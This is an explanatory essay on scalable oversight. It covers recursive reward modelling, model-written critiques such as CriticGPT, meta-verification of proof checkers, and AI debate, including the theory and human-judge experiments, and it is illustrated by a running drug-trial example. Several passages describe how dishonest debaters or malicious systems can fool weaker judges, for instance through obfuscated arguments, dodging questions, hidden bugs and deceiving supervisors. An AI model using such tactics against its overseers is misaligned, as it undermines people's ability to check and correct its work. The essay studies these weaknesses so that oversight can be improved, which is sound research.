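"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" assumes that systems can learn people's intentions accurately enough from feedback, and that for many tasks evaluating a result is easier than producing it. The recursion also requires that errors don't build up from round to round, which the paper treats as an important open question. If errors stay within bounds, the paper argues, something like mathematical induction could show that every system in the series is sound, because the first is sound and each sound system produces a sound successor.

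Their case for easier evaluation draws on computer science. With known methods, it can take exponentially long to find a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once, but checking a proposed trip is quick. In logical notation, the search for a good answer $x$ resembles the statement on the left, and adding a critic gives the one on the right:

$$\exists x\;\varphi(x) \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \exists x\,\forall y\;\varphi(x,y)$$

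The right-hand statement means that some answer $x$ withstands every objection $y$. Each further round adds another such layer. In practice, the judge sees only the objections the critic raises, so C withstands them all if the critic overlooks the exclusions.

Leike and colleagues accept that the assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, where the answer itself takes no effort to produce. They think it holds again when the user also wants an explanation, because checking an explanation is typically easier than producing one. This applies to the drug question, but answer B shows that an explanation also has to be checked against the report.

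Jan Leike later defended the assumption that evaluating work is easier than producing it in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. He estimates that writing a paper for a leading machine-learning conference takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total, and separate committees still agreed on 77 per cent of accept-or-reject decisions. But buyers of food supplements can't test the contents without laboratory equipment, and the market is often full of poor products. Deliberate deception makes evaluation even harder. If a reviewer can't safely run a program, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding a flaw that a malicious system has hidden in it. Leike expects recursive reward modelling to work only for long enough to supervise AI systems that do alignment research.

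### How errors add up

Suppose the verdict on a trial requires five sub-judgements, such as whether the analysis counts everyone and whether the patients knew who was getting the drug. If each is right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five are right 77 per cent of the time. If each of the five in turn depends on five smaller judgements, all 25 are right only 28 per cent of the time:

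$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77, \qquad 0.95^{25} \approx 0.28$$

The final verdict will be right more often than this, because some mistakes cancel out or don't matter. If it is right half the time when at least one of the 25 judgements is wrong, it is right 64 per cent of the time overall. But more than half of these right verdicts involve a mistaken sub-judgement, and a test of accuracy would count them all as successes, as it does B.

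The usual reply is that people and models can check each other's work. If three independent checkers make each sub-judgement and the majority decides, all 25 are right 83 per cent of the time. Five checkers raise this to 97 per cent but require 125 checks. A second look can also help. If it corrects four out of five mistakes and introduces no new ones, all 25 are right 78 per cent of the time. Leike and colleagues likewise suggest using several systems together and training systems to look for mistakes.

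This reply depends on the checkers making different mistakes, which is unlikely if they are copies of one model. In the last two rows of the table, each checker is still right 95 per cent of the time, but on 2 per cent of sub-judgements all the checkers make the same mistake.

| How each sub-judgement is checked | All 5 right | All 25 right |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 77% | 28% |
| Majority of three independent checkers | 96% | 83% |
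| Majority of three checkers with a shared blind spot | 89% | 56% |
| Majority of any number of checkers with that blind spot | At most 90% | At most 60% |

Errors can also cluster in particular trials. If all 25 sub-judgements tend to fail together, they will all be right in up to 95 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent if they fail independently. But the other 5 per cent might be the trials that report exclusions in a footnote. Training would then teach a model that flawed analyses of this kind earn approval.

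### Summaries built from summaries

In an early test of whether errors build up, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarise books that averaged over 100,000 words (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*). Their software cut each book into short passages. People wrote summaries of passages and compared summaries by the model, and the researchers trained the model on both. The software then joined neighbouring summaries, and the researchers trained the model in the same way to summarise the combined text. These steps were repeated until one summary covered the whole book.

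The people giving feedback compared each summary only with the model's immediate input, which at the higher levels was other summaries, so they didn't have to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting judgements on whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

To test the result, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and over 15 per cent scored 5, but on average they were much worse than the human ones. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than summaries at any single level, which Wu and colleagues attribute to accumulated errors. A model trained only on the opening passages and the first joined summary did about as well as one trained on every level.

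Some mistakes came from dividing up the text. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model hadn't seen the rest of the chapter and summarised this as a proposal of marriage. Wu and colleagues also worry that the model could miss themes that build up through small details, each too minor to appear in a chapter summary.

The missing deaths could go unnoticed in the same way. A summary of the trial's methods might leave out the early exclusions as a technical detail, while a summary of its results accurately gave death rates of 6.25 and 10 per cent. A rater with only these two summaries would find nothing wrong with C. She could trace the 6.25 per cent back to the original report, but would have no reason to.

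### Detecting a flaw and explaining it

Critics read the full text and point out possible flaws to the rater. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to list flaws in summaries that answered a question about a passage. People who saw up to eight model-written critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws than those who worked alone. For model-written summaries, the share in which people found flaws rose from 54 to 78 per cent with critiques, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

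People might simply have accepted more false criticisms, so the researchers also used summaries in which the writers had deliberately planted a misleading flaw. People found the planted flaw 45 per cent of the time with help and 27 per cent without it. The summaries' writers judged 71 per cent of the criticisms valid with help and 73 per cent without it. So people found more real flaws with help, and their criticisms were not noticeably less reliable, but they still missed more than half of the planted flaws. Most of the model's critiques were about omissions, and C's flaw is also an omission.

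Saunders and colleagues then compared three abilities: producing a good answer, detecting that an answer is flawed and explaining the flaw. They had a model write two answers and measured how much the result improved when they kept the one judged better. To measure detection, they kept the answer that the model rated less likely to be flawed. To measure explanation, they kept the answer whose critiques revealed less severe flaws, as judged by people. On the summaries, choosing by detection worked better than choosing by explanation, and the gap didn't shrink in larger models. Detection also worked better on a set of logic puzzles, but explanation worked better on addition problems and a reading quiz.

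Saunders and colleagues take the gap on summaries to mean models may have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their critiques. But they suggest that the model might instead recognise a careless author's style and mark an answer down without having found any flaw. Its verdict would then often be right for the wrong kind of reason, as with answer D. Leike writes in his essay that the gap is surprisingly small and that OpenAI struggled to find clear examples of it in later tests, though he finds it worrying that larger models don't close it.

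A developer who rewards answers by the detection score might get more accurate training labels. But if the model rejects C and can't produce a reason, the judge has to accept the verdict without any reasoning to check.

### Critics that invent bugs

OpenAI researchers later trained a model, CriticGPT, to critique computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in programs written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors then compared critiques of the altered programs, and the researchers used RLHF to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the contractors would rate highly.

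Planting the bugs made it easier to reward the right reasons. A contractor who knows the bug can tell whether a critique identifies it, even if another critique sounds more impressive. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, perhaps because contractors agreed less about which critiques were better.

CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent around 50 minutes on each program. But it reported more bugs that didn't exist and raised more trivial objections. Reviewers who edited its critiques reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT alone, though more than reviewers working unaided.

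A critique with more objections is more likely to include both the real bug and an invented one. Suppose each objection has a 30 per cent chance of identifying the bug and a 20 per cent chance of being invented, independently of the others. A critique with four objections then identifies the bug 76 per cent of the time but contains at least one invention 59 per cent of the time. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance between finding bugs and inventing them, but didn't know which setting would produce the best training labels.

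They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that one person had rated flawless, most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, people who reviewed the answer agreed 24 per cent of the time that the problem substantially lowered its rating. When a second person checked answers rated flawless without a critique, they marked down 6 per cent. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only answers the critic had flagged, but the result suggests that critics can find mistakes in labels that developers already use.

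McAleese and colleagues didn't train a model on the improved labels. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, and warned that critics could introduce new, consistent biases. If CriticGPT regularly objected to a harmless way of writing code, and reviewers believed it, a reward model would learn to penalise that style.

### Critiques of critiques

If a critique is hard to judge, another critic can review it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether each level of review is easier than the one below. Their 32 participants answered multiple-choice exam questions. At the first level of review, a participant saw two earlier answers with their reasoning and gave a verdict. The second level added two critiques of those answers, and the third added two critiques of those critiques.

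The table shows how often the participants chose the right option. The questions in the lower three rows were harder, and a Qwen language model wrote the answers and critiques that the participants reviewed.

| Exam and source of the material | Answering alone | Critique | Critique of critiques | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, written by people | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 67.2% |
| Maths, written by people | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 93.8% |
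| Maths, smaller Qwen model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Maths, larger Qwen model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, smaller Qwen model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |

More people contribute to a third-level verdict than to a single answer, so Wen and colleagues also compared the verdict with a vote that took similar effort. On the first set of maths questions, the third level was right 93.8 per cent of the time, while a vote among seven people who answered separately was right 85.9 per cent of the time. A vote among people at the second level reached 91.2 per cent, fewer than two questions below the third level on a test of 64.

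When people reviewed a model's work, the third level of review did slightly worse than the second. The drops are small and may be due to chance, or they may have occurred because one model wrote everything the participants read, so the critiques may have shared its mistakes. Wen and colleagues also found that models had notable difficulty with the higher levels of review when they did all the reviewing.

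The experiment scored only the chosen option, so a participant could have been right after accepting a false criticism. It also didn't use the verdicts to train a model.

### Checking the checker's objections

Proof checkers show what happens when a critic is rewarded only for its verdict. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a reward model that writes out the problems it finds in a mathematical proof before giving a score. The score is 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. At first, the checker's reward depended on how close its score $s'$ came to an expert's score $s$, and on whether it used the required format:

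$$R_{\text{checker}} = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \big(1 - |s' - s|\big)$$

A checker could therefore reject a flawed proof because of an invented error and still earn the full reward. This is the same fault as in answer B, but here it is in the judge.

Shao and colleagues' solution was to train a second model to check whether the problems really existed and justified the score. Experts rated examples of the first checker's work to provide the training data. The researchers then multiplied the checker's reward by the second model's rating, $R_{\text{meta}}$:

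$$R_{\text{checker}} = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \big(1 - |s' - s|\big) \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

A correct score given for an invented reason now earns the checker nothing if its analysis is rated 0. The average rating of the checker's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 while its scores remained equally accurate, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the improvement. However, the ratings came from the same model whose ratings the checker had been trained to increase, so they may overstate the gain.

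The checker then served as the reward model for a system that writes proofs. This system also had to assess its own work, and its reward, as long as it kept to the format, was

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self-assessment}}$$

A proof with a fatal flaw could still receive a reward of 0.24 if the system correctly identified the flaw, but received nothing if the system claimed the proof was perfect. A proof with minor errors received 0.62 with an accurate self-assessment and at most 0.50 with a claim of perfection. Honest criticism therefore increased the reward, though a complete proof received the most.

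As the system improved, its proofs became harder to check and provided new training material for the checker. The researchers labelled the proofs automatically by running the checker several times on each one and using further checks to confirm the problems it reported. In the last two rounds, these labels replaced human ones entirely. Quality checks showed that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgements.

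With a lot of computing time, the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. The same model wrote and checked these proofs, so its 64 checks of each one could all have missed the same error. But human experts also assessed the best proofs, so the results are much stronger evidence than the model's own checks would be.

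Mathematics suits this method unusually well because a proof has to include everything its conclusion depends on, and is incomplete if a necessary step is missing. The argument for C, by contrast, looks complete unless the checker knows about patients left out of it.

### How much of the recursion researchers have tested

| Experiment | Help given to the judge | Did the assisted judgements train a model? |
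|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Summaries of parts, at several levels | Yes, but training on all levels didn't improve the summaries |
| Saunders and colleagues | One level of critiques | No |
| McAleese and colleagues | One level of critiques | No |
| Wen and colleagues | Up to three levels of review | No |
| Shao and colleagues | Critiques and checks on them | Yes, with no human labels in the last two rounds |

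Wu and colleagues tested a limited version of the full recursion. People judged at every level, but the task was always to summarise, and the software divided it up in a fixed way. Shao and colleagues ran repeated rounds in which a checker and a system that writes proofs improved each other. Their method replaced human judges, whereas the original proposal is to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone.

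None of these experiments shows people training a series of helpers, each on a harder kind of task, and ending up with a better model than direct labelling would have produced. McAleese and colleagues call their critic only the first step of recursive reward modelling, and say they don't know when a second step would be worthwhile.

Some questions may also have no simpler questions to start from. Saunders and colleagues give the example of how to solve climate change, which raises difficult economic questions whose answers may in turn depend on forecasts of the effects of climate change.

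### The four answers with a critic

A good critic would make the most difference to answer C. It could point out the 20 missing deaths and calculate that 10 per cent of the patients in each group died. The rater could then confirm both points and reject C, however confident it sounded. The critic could also point her to the page of the report that shows neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting the drug, so she would score B below A.

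An unreliable critic could lower A's score by objecting that trials routinely exclude early deaths. This objection sounds like expert knowledge and is harder to check than a page number. A rater who believed it would penalise the right answer for giving a good reason.

A critic can also reject C for a bad reason. Suppose its critique is that the trial is unsound because the patients knew who was getting the drug. A rater who accepts this reaches the right verdict on C, but she will also approve B, which makes the same false claim. Over many such judgements, training would favour answers like B. A second critic that checked the claim against the report could prevent this, provided it hadn't learned the same mistake.

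A critic that reads only the answer and the report can't tell D from A. But Leike and colleagues say a helper could also assist by interpreting a system's internal workings. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) treats people's ability to use such tools against deception as one of the main challenges for recursive reward modelling. A helper could also ask D's model the drug question again in a confident tone and tell the rater that the answer had changed to yes, which would give her a reason to score D below A. In the experiments on critiques, the helpers commented only on the text.

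## Debate between AI systems

A critic can mislead a judge if nobody has a reason to reply. Suppose a critic objects to answer A by saying that trials routinely exclude early deaths. The right reply is that the company excluded them only among the treated patients, and debate rewards a second AI system for giving that reply.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) arrived at debate by extending critiques. A criticism may be flawed, and so may the reply to it, so a debate continues until the judge has heard enough to decide.

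### The rules

In the simplest version, two AI systems, usually called Alice and Bob, compete to convince a human judge:

1. Both see the question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads everything and picks a winner. The instruction might be to choose whichever system said the most useful true thing.
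5. The winner gains what the loser loses. With payoffs of 1 and −1, a system that wins with probability $p$ can expect $2p - 1$, and its opponent $1 - 2p$.

Alice and Bob can be copies of one model that improves by playing against itself, as programs have done in chess and Go. To save human time, developers can train a reward model on the verdicts and let it judge most of the debates. After training, a user needs only the answer from step 2.

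Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice had switched to Hawaii instead of attacking Bali, she should have lost, because Bali was a good enough rebuttal to Alaska.

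The full reason for an answer is a tree of points and counterpoints too big to show to anyone. A debate follows a single path through the tree. If both sides make their best move at every turn, the result is evidence about the rest of the tree. Similarly, an amateur who watches one game between two Go professionals learns something about which is stronger, even though she can't assess their individual moves.

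The argument for debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting. If it does, they hope that both systems will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither could do better by changing only its own strategy. Neither system has to lie, since Bob can agree with Alice's answer and compete on how well he supports it.

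### How far a weak judge could reach

The main theoretical argument for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. A problem is in P if the time needed grows at most polynomially with the size of the question, for example with its square. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes far longer. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. It includes all of NP and, most researchers believe, many other problems, such as working out who wins a turn-limited game of Go with perfect play.

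When one system presents an answer with its evidence and the judge checks it, the method reaches the problems in NP. Irving and colleagues prove that a debate with optimal play can reach all of PSPACE with a judge who is no more powerful. In logical notation, Alice wins if

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

Here $q$ is the question, $H$ is the judge and the $x$'s are statements. The formula means that Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make a further statement, and so on, until the judge finds in her favour. One round of critique gave the first two layers. In the theorem, the number of layers can grow polynomially with the size of the question.

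Counting prime numbers shows how a judge can settle a question she couldn't work through herself. There are eight primes up to 20, but suppose Alice claims nine. She has to split her total, so she says five lie between 1 and 10 and four between 11 and 20. Bob disputes the first half, which really has four. Alice keeps splitting and Bob keeps picking the half with the false count, until she has to defend the claim that a single number, say 9, is prime. The judge only has to check some additions and notice that 9 is 3 times 3. For a range of about a million numbers, twenty halvings would be enough.

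The theorem makes strong assumptions about the judge and the debaters. The judge, $H$, is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and applies its rule without error. The proof chooses a suitable $H$ for each problem but doesn't show that any particular person is suitable. The debaters have unlimited computing power and always play optimally. Irving and colleagues call the argument an analogy.

People fall short of $H$ in several ways. A judge may reject a premise that both debaters accept because it conflicts with what she already believes. She may also have to assess steps that use terms she doesn't know. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a long proof that comes down to whether "free functors" are unique, given that they are the "left adjoints" of "forgetful functors" and that both of these are unique. Someone who has never heard of a functor can see that the conclusion follows.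 Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about relying on such judgments, and leave it to experiments to test how well people make them.

### A hundred steps and one hidden flaw

In 2019, a research team at OpenAI tried the game with people in every role. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates about physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when an ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

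Free-form debates weren't reliable even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from the weak parts of their case. They also changed what their words meant to suit their argument, so "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air inside it.

The team therefore made debaters narrow the dispute to one claim at a time and added cross-examination. A debater could question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which didn't know what had happened since. If the copy always says that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater can attack whichever step that meaning makes false. If its answers vary, the debater can show the judge the contradiction. People can't copy themselves, so the human debaters used approximations, such as going back and replaying a round.

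These changes left a more serious problem, which Barnes and Christiano call obfuscated arguments in *Debate update*. Suppose Alice argues in a hundred steps that a bridge will carry a certain load. The conclusion depends on every step, and one of them is wrong. Both debaters know that the bridge will fail, because they have seen how similar bridges behave, but neither can tell which step is wrong. Bob can honestly say only that there must be a flaw somewhere and that each step has a 1 per cent chance of being it.

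A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 10 per cent chance of finding the flaw. Say she began by thinking it equally likely that the argument was sound or had one flaw. After ten clean checks, the probability of a flaw is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.47$$

so she has learned almost nothing. If the bridge were safe and Alice had a sound hundred-step argument, a dishonest Bob could make the same complaint, and the judge would see much the same thing. If she accepts every argument that nobody can fault, she will accept the false one. If she rejects long arguments that might contain a flaw, she will reject the true one too.

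Barnes and Christiano give a simple example from cryptography. Computers can quickly show that RSA-2048, a number with more than 600 digits, is not prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. A dishonest debater picks a smaller number and claims that RSA-2048 has no factor below it and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably say which would be able to factor RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a judge, since the two sides' arguments look so different. But as far as they could tell, debaters could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, and these were hard to distinguish from honest ones.

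A debater can argue for an answer by choosing a substantial sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if it is wrong, arguing that it supports the answer, and repeating the process. After enough repetitions, a debater with a wrong answer has accumulated false sub-claims that nobody has identified as false.

### Betting on where the flaw is

An early response was to reduce the computation the honest debater needs. In the 2018 theorem, an honest debater might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which a polynomial number is enough, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. But the debaters then have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge, so they lose the advantage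 of following a single path through it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the single path but changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true, and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks the sub-claim to pursue and says whether his estimate for it is too high, too low or about right. She is rewarded if his estimates in the next round are inconsistent with that estimate in the direction she named. In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces Bob's next estimates.

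In the bridge case, suppose Alice divides the argument in half each time. Bob is certain that it contains a flaw, so he gives each half a 50 per cent chance of containing it. His estimate falls to 25 per cent for a quarter of the argument and, after seven halvings, to about 1 per cent for a single step. The judge checks that step and almost certainly finds it sound. Bob's estimate is then only about one percentage point out, so Alice gains very little. Bob can keep his estimates consistent throughout without knowing where the flaw is.

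The difficulty is that Bob could treat a sound argument in the same way. Honest provers can therefore be sure of winning only with arguments that are stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of differing from the truth,

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

A small $\rho$ means that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. Suppose a conclusion depends on whether most of 90 studies support it, and 60 do. The majority is lost only if at least 15 of those 60 are wrong. If exactly 15 are wrong, and the errors are equally likely to be in any of the 60, each study has a one in four chance of being wrong while the conclusion is certain to change, so $\rho$ is 4. In the hundred-step argument, one error is enough to change the conclusion. If that error is equally likely to be in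 any step, each step has a one in a hundred chance of being wrong, so $\rho$ is 100.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also require that some model can answer every sub-claim in the honest argument. If either condition fails, a true claim can lose, but a false claim still can't win on average. They suggest sending mathematical proofs, which are as fragile as the bridge argument, to a proof-checking program and using debate for questions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

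The guarantee also holds only on average over a range of questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. The bound on Bob's effort contains the factor $q2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of sub-claims per round. This factor is 128 for two sub-claims and about 10 billion for ten. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but its procedure for constructing him requires the true answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds him. In July 2026, the current main theorem replaced an earlier version that had relied on a faulty definition of stability.

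### How much the judge has to check

Two papers from 2026 differ widely on how much human judgement a debate needs because they make different assumptions about Bob.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits of the question and transcript that a judge has to read. They call the smallest sufficient number the debate query complexity. In their method, Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. If each step combines two earlier results, the judge reads Bob's pointer, the result of the disputed step and its two inputs. For a computation with $m$ steps, that comes to

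$$\log_2 m + 3$$

bits. A hundred steps would take ten bits, seven of them for the pointer. For a question a million bits long, the paper gives a figure of around 20, however hard the problem. Almost the same class of problems as in the 2018 theorem needs only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

But in this calculation, Bob can find any flaw, however much computing that takes. The calculation therefore leaves out obfuscated arguments, in which the judge could quickly check the faulty step but no one can point to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when debaters have limited computing power, and whether debates between real language models are as efficient.

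*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) assumes that Bob can't find the flaw. In its protocol, Alice divides her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob can win at once by showing that her argument is too sensitive, meaning its $\rho$ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much the conclusion relies on each, and the debate continues there. After a set number of levels, the judge checks the claim they have reached.

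If Alice says that 60 of the 90 studies support the conclusion when at most half do, she must have misreported at least 15 of them. Bob would catch her at least a quarter of the time by checking one of the 60 at random, and about 96 per cent of the time with eleven independent checks. But if she had claimed a bare majority of 46, she might have misreported only one, and Bob might have to check all 46 to find it. Under a limit of 4, she would lose for relying on so fragile an argument.

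With $d$ levels, one debate exposes a false answer with a probability of at least $\rho^{-d}$. If $\rho$ is 4 and there are two levels, this minimum is one in 16, and 47 debates would give at least a 95 per cent chance of exposing the false answer. If each claim had 99 sub-claims, checking everything would take 9,801 judgements.

Unlike in prover-estimator debate, this guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, something it can consult but not look inside. A substantially better protocol would have to assume something about how people judge. The hundred-step argument therefore takes ten bits if Bob can find the flaw and roughly a hundred checks if he can't.

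### Judges' accuracy in early experiments

Irving and colleagues ran a small first experiment without language. Two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit, and each argued for a different digit by revealing one pixel at a time to an image classifier, which served as the judge. With six random pixels, the classifier was right 59.4 per cent of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels and had to commit to their answers beforehand, the honest debater won 88.9 per cent of the time. When the dishonest debater could change its answer, the honest one won 74.4 per cent of the time.

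The lies that succeeded mostly involved the digits 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues think this is because debaters could reveal only pixels that contained ink. An honest debater therefore couldn't show that a 5 was not an 8 by pointing to a blank spot where an 8 would have a line. Answer C has the same kind of flaw, which a debater can expose only by showing the judge what is missing.

Four groups of researchers then tested debates in words, using people and language models from 2024 or earlier. Three of them used hard reading questions about long texts. Alicia Parrish and colleagues, one of the three, found in 2022 that people who read one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer were no more accurate than people who read no arguments. A second round of counter-arguments didn't help either.

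Julian Michael and colleagues had better results in 2023 with human debaters who could quote from a story that the judge hadn't read. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debates and 74 per cent after consultancy, in which they heard from a single adviser. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after these debates, compared with 60 per cent when they had neither the text nor any arguments. When weaker models were the judges, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent.

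Zachary Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison in 2024 to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images, with weaker language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant's side at random. But debate clearly beat direct answering, where the judge answers alone, only on tasks with a text the judge couldn't see, and the results were mixed on the other tasks.

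None of these groups used the verdicts to train a model by reinforcement learning. Accuracy also doesn't show whether judges were following the arguments. More recent studies address that question, such as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

### Advisers who have to defend a false answer

Outperforming consultancy is weaker evidence for debate than it seems. In the standard version of consultancy, the consultant is randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or a wrong one, so the judge can learn nothing from which side it takes. A judge who always believes the consultant will be right half the time.

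In ordinary use, a model gives the answer it finds most likely, and assigning it a side at random discards that information. When Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues let a model choose its side on maths problems, it was right more than 90 per cent of the time. A judge who trusted it would have beaten the 84 per cent that Michael and colleagues measured after debates, though the questions were different. Judges using consultancy scored far below an unaided judge on the maths problems, so a method could beat consultancy by a wide margin and still be worse than giving the judge no help.

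Random assignment is useful because a model that had learned to deceive its supervisors wouldn't choose the right side 90 per cent of the time, and blind trust would offer no protection against it. Michael and colleagues found some evidence that debate improves as debaters become more skilful, as a safeguard should, whereas consultancy gets worse with more skilful advisers. Forced consultancy is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a hostile adviser, but a poor measure of what debate adds to a model that is usually trying to be right.

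Kenton and colleagues also tried a version in which consultants and debaters chose which answer to argue for. Judges accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy. This version compares the two methods more fairly, because in both of them the model's choice gives the judge information about which answer is right.

### Hidden text and visible arguments

Much of the gain in the reading experiments may have come from the passages that debaters quoted. In the study by Khan and colleagues, judges without help had never seen the story. Debaters quoted from it, so the improvement in accuracy from 60 to 88 per cent reflects both the quotations and the arguments. Separating the two effects requires a third group of judges who see the quotations without the arguments.

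In a comparison of this kind by Parrish and colleagues, passages that people had selected from the text made judges more accurate, but the written arguments didn't. Kenton and colleagues got mixed results when no text was hidden from the judge, and debate gave a small gain on the maths problems, which the judge could see in full. These results also suggest that arguments alone do little to improve judges' accuracy.

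Researchers hid the text from the judge deliberately. Debate is meant for AI systems that reason better than their judges, but in 2018 no such systems existed for questions in ordinary language. Irving and colleagues therefore proposed giving the debaters information that the judge lacks, so that an advantage in knowledge would stand in for an advantage in reasoning. The two differ because a decisive quotation gives the judge a new fact, whereas a judge who already has all the facts needs help to see what follows from them, and a skilful opponent can make that harder.

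The drug trial lies between these cases. The judge has the report, but it is 30 pages long and she may not have read the page about exclusions. If she hasn't, a debater who sends her to that page gives her new information, and the reading experiments suggest that this can help a good deal. If she has read the page but thinks the exclusion is harmless, the debater has to change her mind by argument, and the evidence that debate helps with this is much weaker.

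### When the best judgement can't be put into words

A model may make accurate judgements that it can't explain. Suppose it has learned from thousands of medical trials to recognise a pattern of results that rarely replicates, but can't say which features it is recognising. In a debate, it would probably lose to an opponent with a clear argument that the results are reliable. Training would then teach the model to give the answer it can defend best, even when its own judgement is more accurate.

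Debate can reward a less accurate model over a more accurate one. Suppose that on 70 of 100 questions, a model's judgement and the best available argument point to the same answer, which is right 63 times. On the other 30, the judgement is right 20 times and the argument 10 times, but judges side with the argument 27 times. A model that follows its judgement gets 83 answers right but wins only three of the 30 disputes, while one that follows the argument gets 73 right and wins 27.

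Barnes and colleagues dropped a physics question about slinky springs from their debates between human experts because videos showed what the spring did, but none of the debaters could easily find a compelling explanation. They say they neither expect nor require debate to work when a debater can offer only unexplained evidence. Barnes and Christiano add that experts are often justified in being 90 per cent confident of something even when they can't write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check at every step.

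Supporters of debate once hoped that a model wouldn't need to write out its whole argument, only to expand whichever part its opponent challenged. But a model whose concepts differ from the judge's may be unable to find the flaw in an argument built from the judge's concepts. Obfuscated arguments rely on this difficulty, so Barnes and Christiano came to see the earlier hope as too optimistic.

Another possible answer is to let the model cite its record. If it has been right in 80 per cent of similar cases, that is a good reason to take its judgement seriously, and one that a judge can check. But someone has to know the right answers in those cases and decide which cases are similar. There may be no record for a new kind of question.

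Irving and colleagues offer a different defence, that people may not want to rely on answers no one can explain. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* likewise describes the aim as a person fully understanding why the answer is correct. Wanting answers people can understand is a reason to accept the lost accuracy, but it doesn't show that the loss is small.

The objection therefore succeeds for questions that depend on this kind of unspoken expertise. It also bears on whether answers respond to good reasons, because a model's unexplained judgement may depend on exactly the right features of a trial and still lose to an argument that played no part in producing anyone's answer. The objection is weak when the decisive reason can be stated in a sentence, as with the 20 missing deaths.

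### Debating the drug trial

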